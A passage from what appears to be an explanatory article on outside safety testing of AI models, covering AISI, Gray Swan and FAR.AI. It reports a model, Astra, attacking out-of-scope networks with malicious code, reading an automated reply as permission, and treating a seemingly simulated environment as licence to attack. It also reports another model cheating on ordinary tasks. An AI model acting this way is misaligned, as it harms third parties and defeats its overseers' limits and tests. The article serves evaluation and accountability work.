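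Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still preparing an attack, so the rates might have been higher with longer runs.

Ten of the scenarios were those in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials, and it attacked in 26 of their 50 runs. If the 29% covers all 500 runs, the rate in the other 90 scenarios was about 26%, so including these ten raised the overall rate only slightly. But the team had also told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, so the 29% does not estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

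The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope, and the public internet was not among them. With this wording, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios. After the team added a sentence stating that everything not listed was out of scope, it attacked in four of 49. A test with only the clearer wording would have made the model look much safer. The team could see how much a clear instruction helps only because it tested both versions.

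Astra often asked for permission first. It could only receive an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs of the ten scenarios. Standard testing software sends the same message, so agents may receive it in many other tests.

Souly and colleagues consider the simulation the main limitation. Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulated environment and gave the fact that it was artificial as a reason to attack. It did so more often than the earlier models, which may explain part of the increase. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it sometimes reported mistakes that did not exist. In one case, it counted 63 characters in a 64-character string and concluded that the string was fake.

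The team had also switched off OpenAI's separate safeguards against cyberattacks, and expected they would have stopped much of the behaviour. The result reflects the model's own tendencies, and a customer using the complete product would face a lower risk.

OpenAI had tested the broader question of whether models go beyond an authorised target, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the opposite of AISI's result. OpenAI's system card did include results from an early version of AISI's test with a less realistic simulation. But it was AISI's scenarios that revealed this weakness in Astra, and AISI chose them because similar attacks had already happened.

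### Who the testers work for and who can check them

Outside testers may depend on the companies they rank. Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Kahn reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the prizes in its October contest. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and reports unflattering results for clients. The tracker shows, for example, that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on ordinary tasks. But a company that sells services to developers still has a reason to avoid tests that would embarrass all of them.

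These services could also weaken the protection that private test items provide. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers private red-teaming by its best contestants and the raw data from their attempts. If a developer trained a model on this data, the model could learn to resist the favourite techniques of people whose attacks also appear in the tracker, even if the developer never saw a test item.

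FAR.AI also has ties to developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists FAR.AI and Gray Swan among one developer's outside testers. The developer could review their findings before publication. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, used to work at Google DeepMind. The leaderboard shows no obvious sign of favouritism, since Google's model came third of four.

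AISI is a government body and does not sell its tests, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to read Astra's full reasoning. It also used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, to run the simulation. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but repeating some scenarios with a different simulator would be a simple way to check.

Publishing all the test items would let developers train on them and could help criminals, but keeping them private prevents outsiders from finding bad questions or grading errors. AISI published the starting material for five randomly chosen scenarios, which lets readers judge their realism without seeing the whole test.

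FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report but offers the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers. It gave developers this version before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Developers can now fix the weaknesses it describes, so a better score on the same attacks next year would be weak evidence of greater security in general. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to revise the test, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for the next version.
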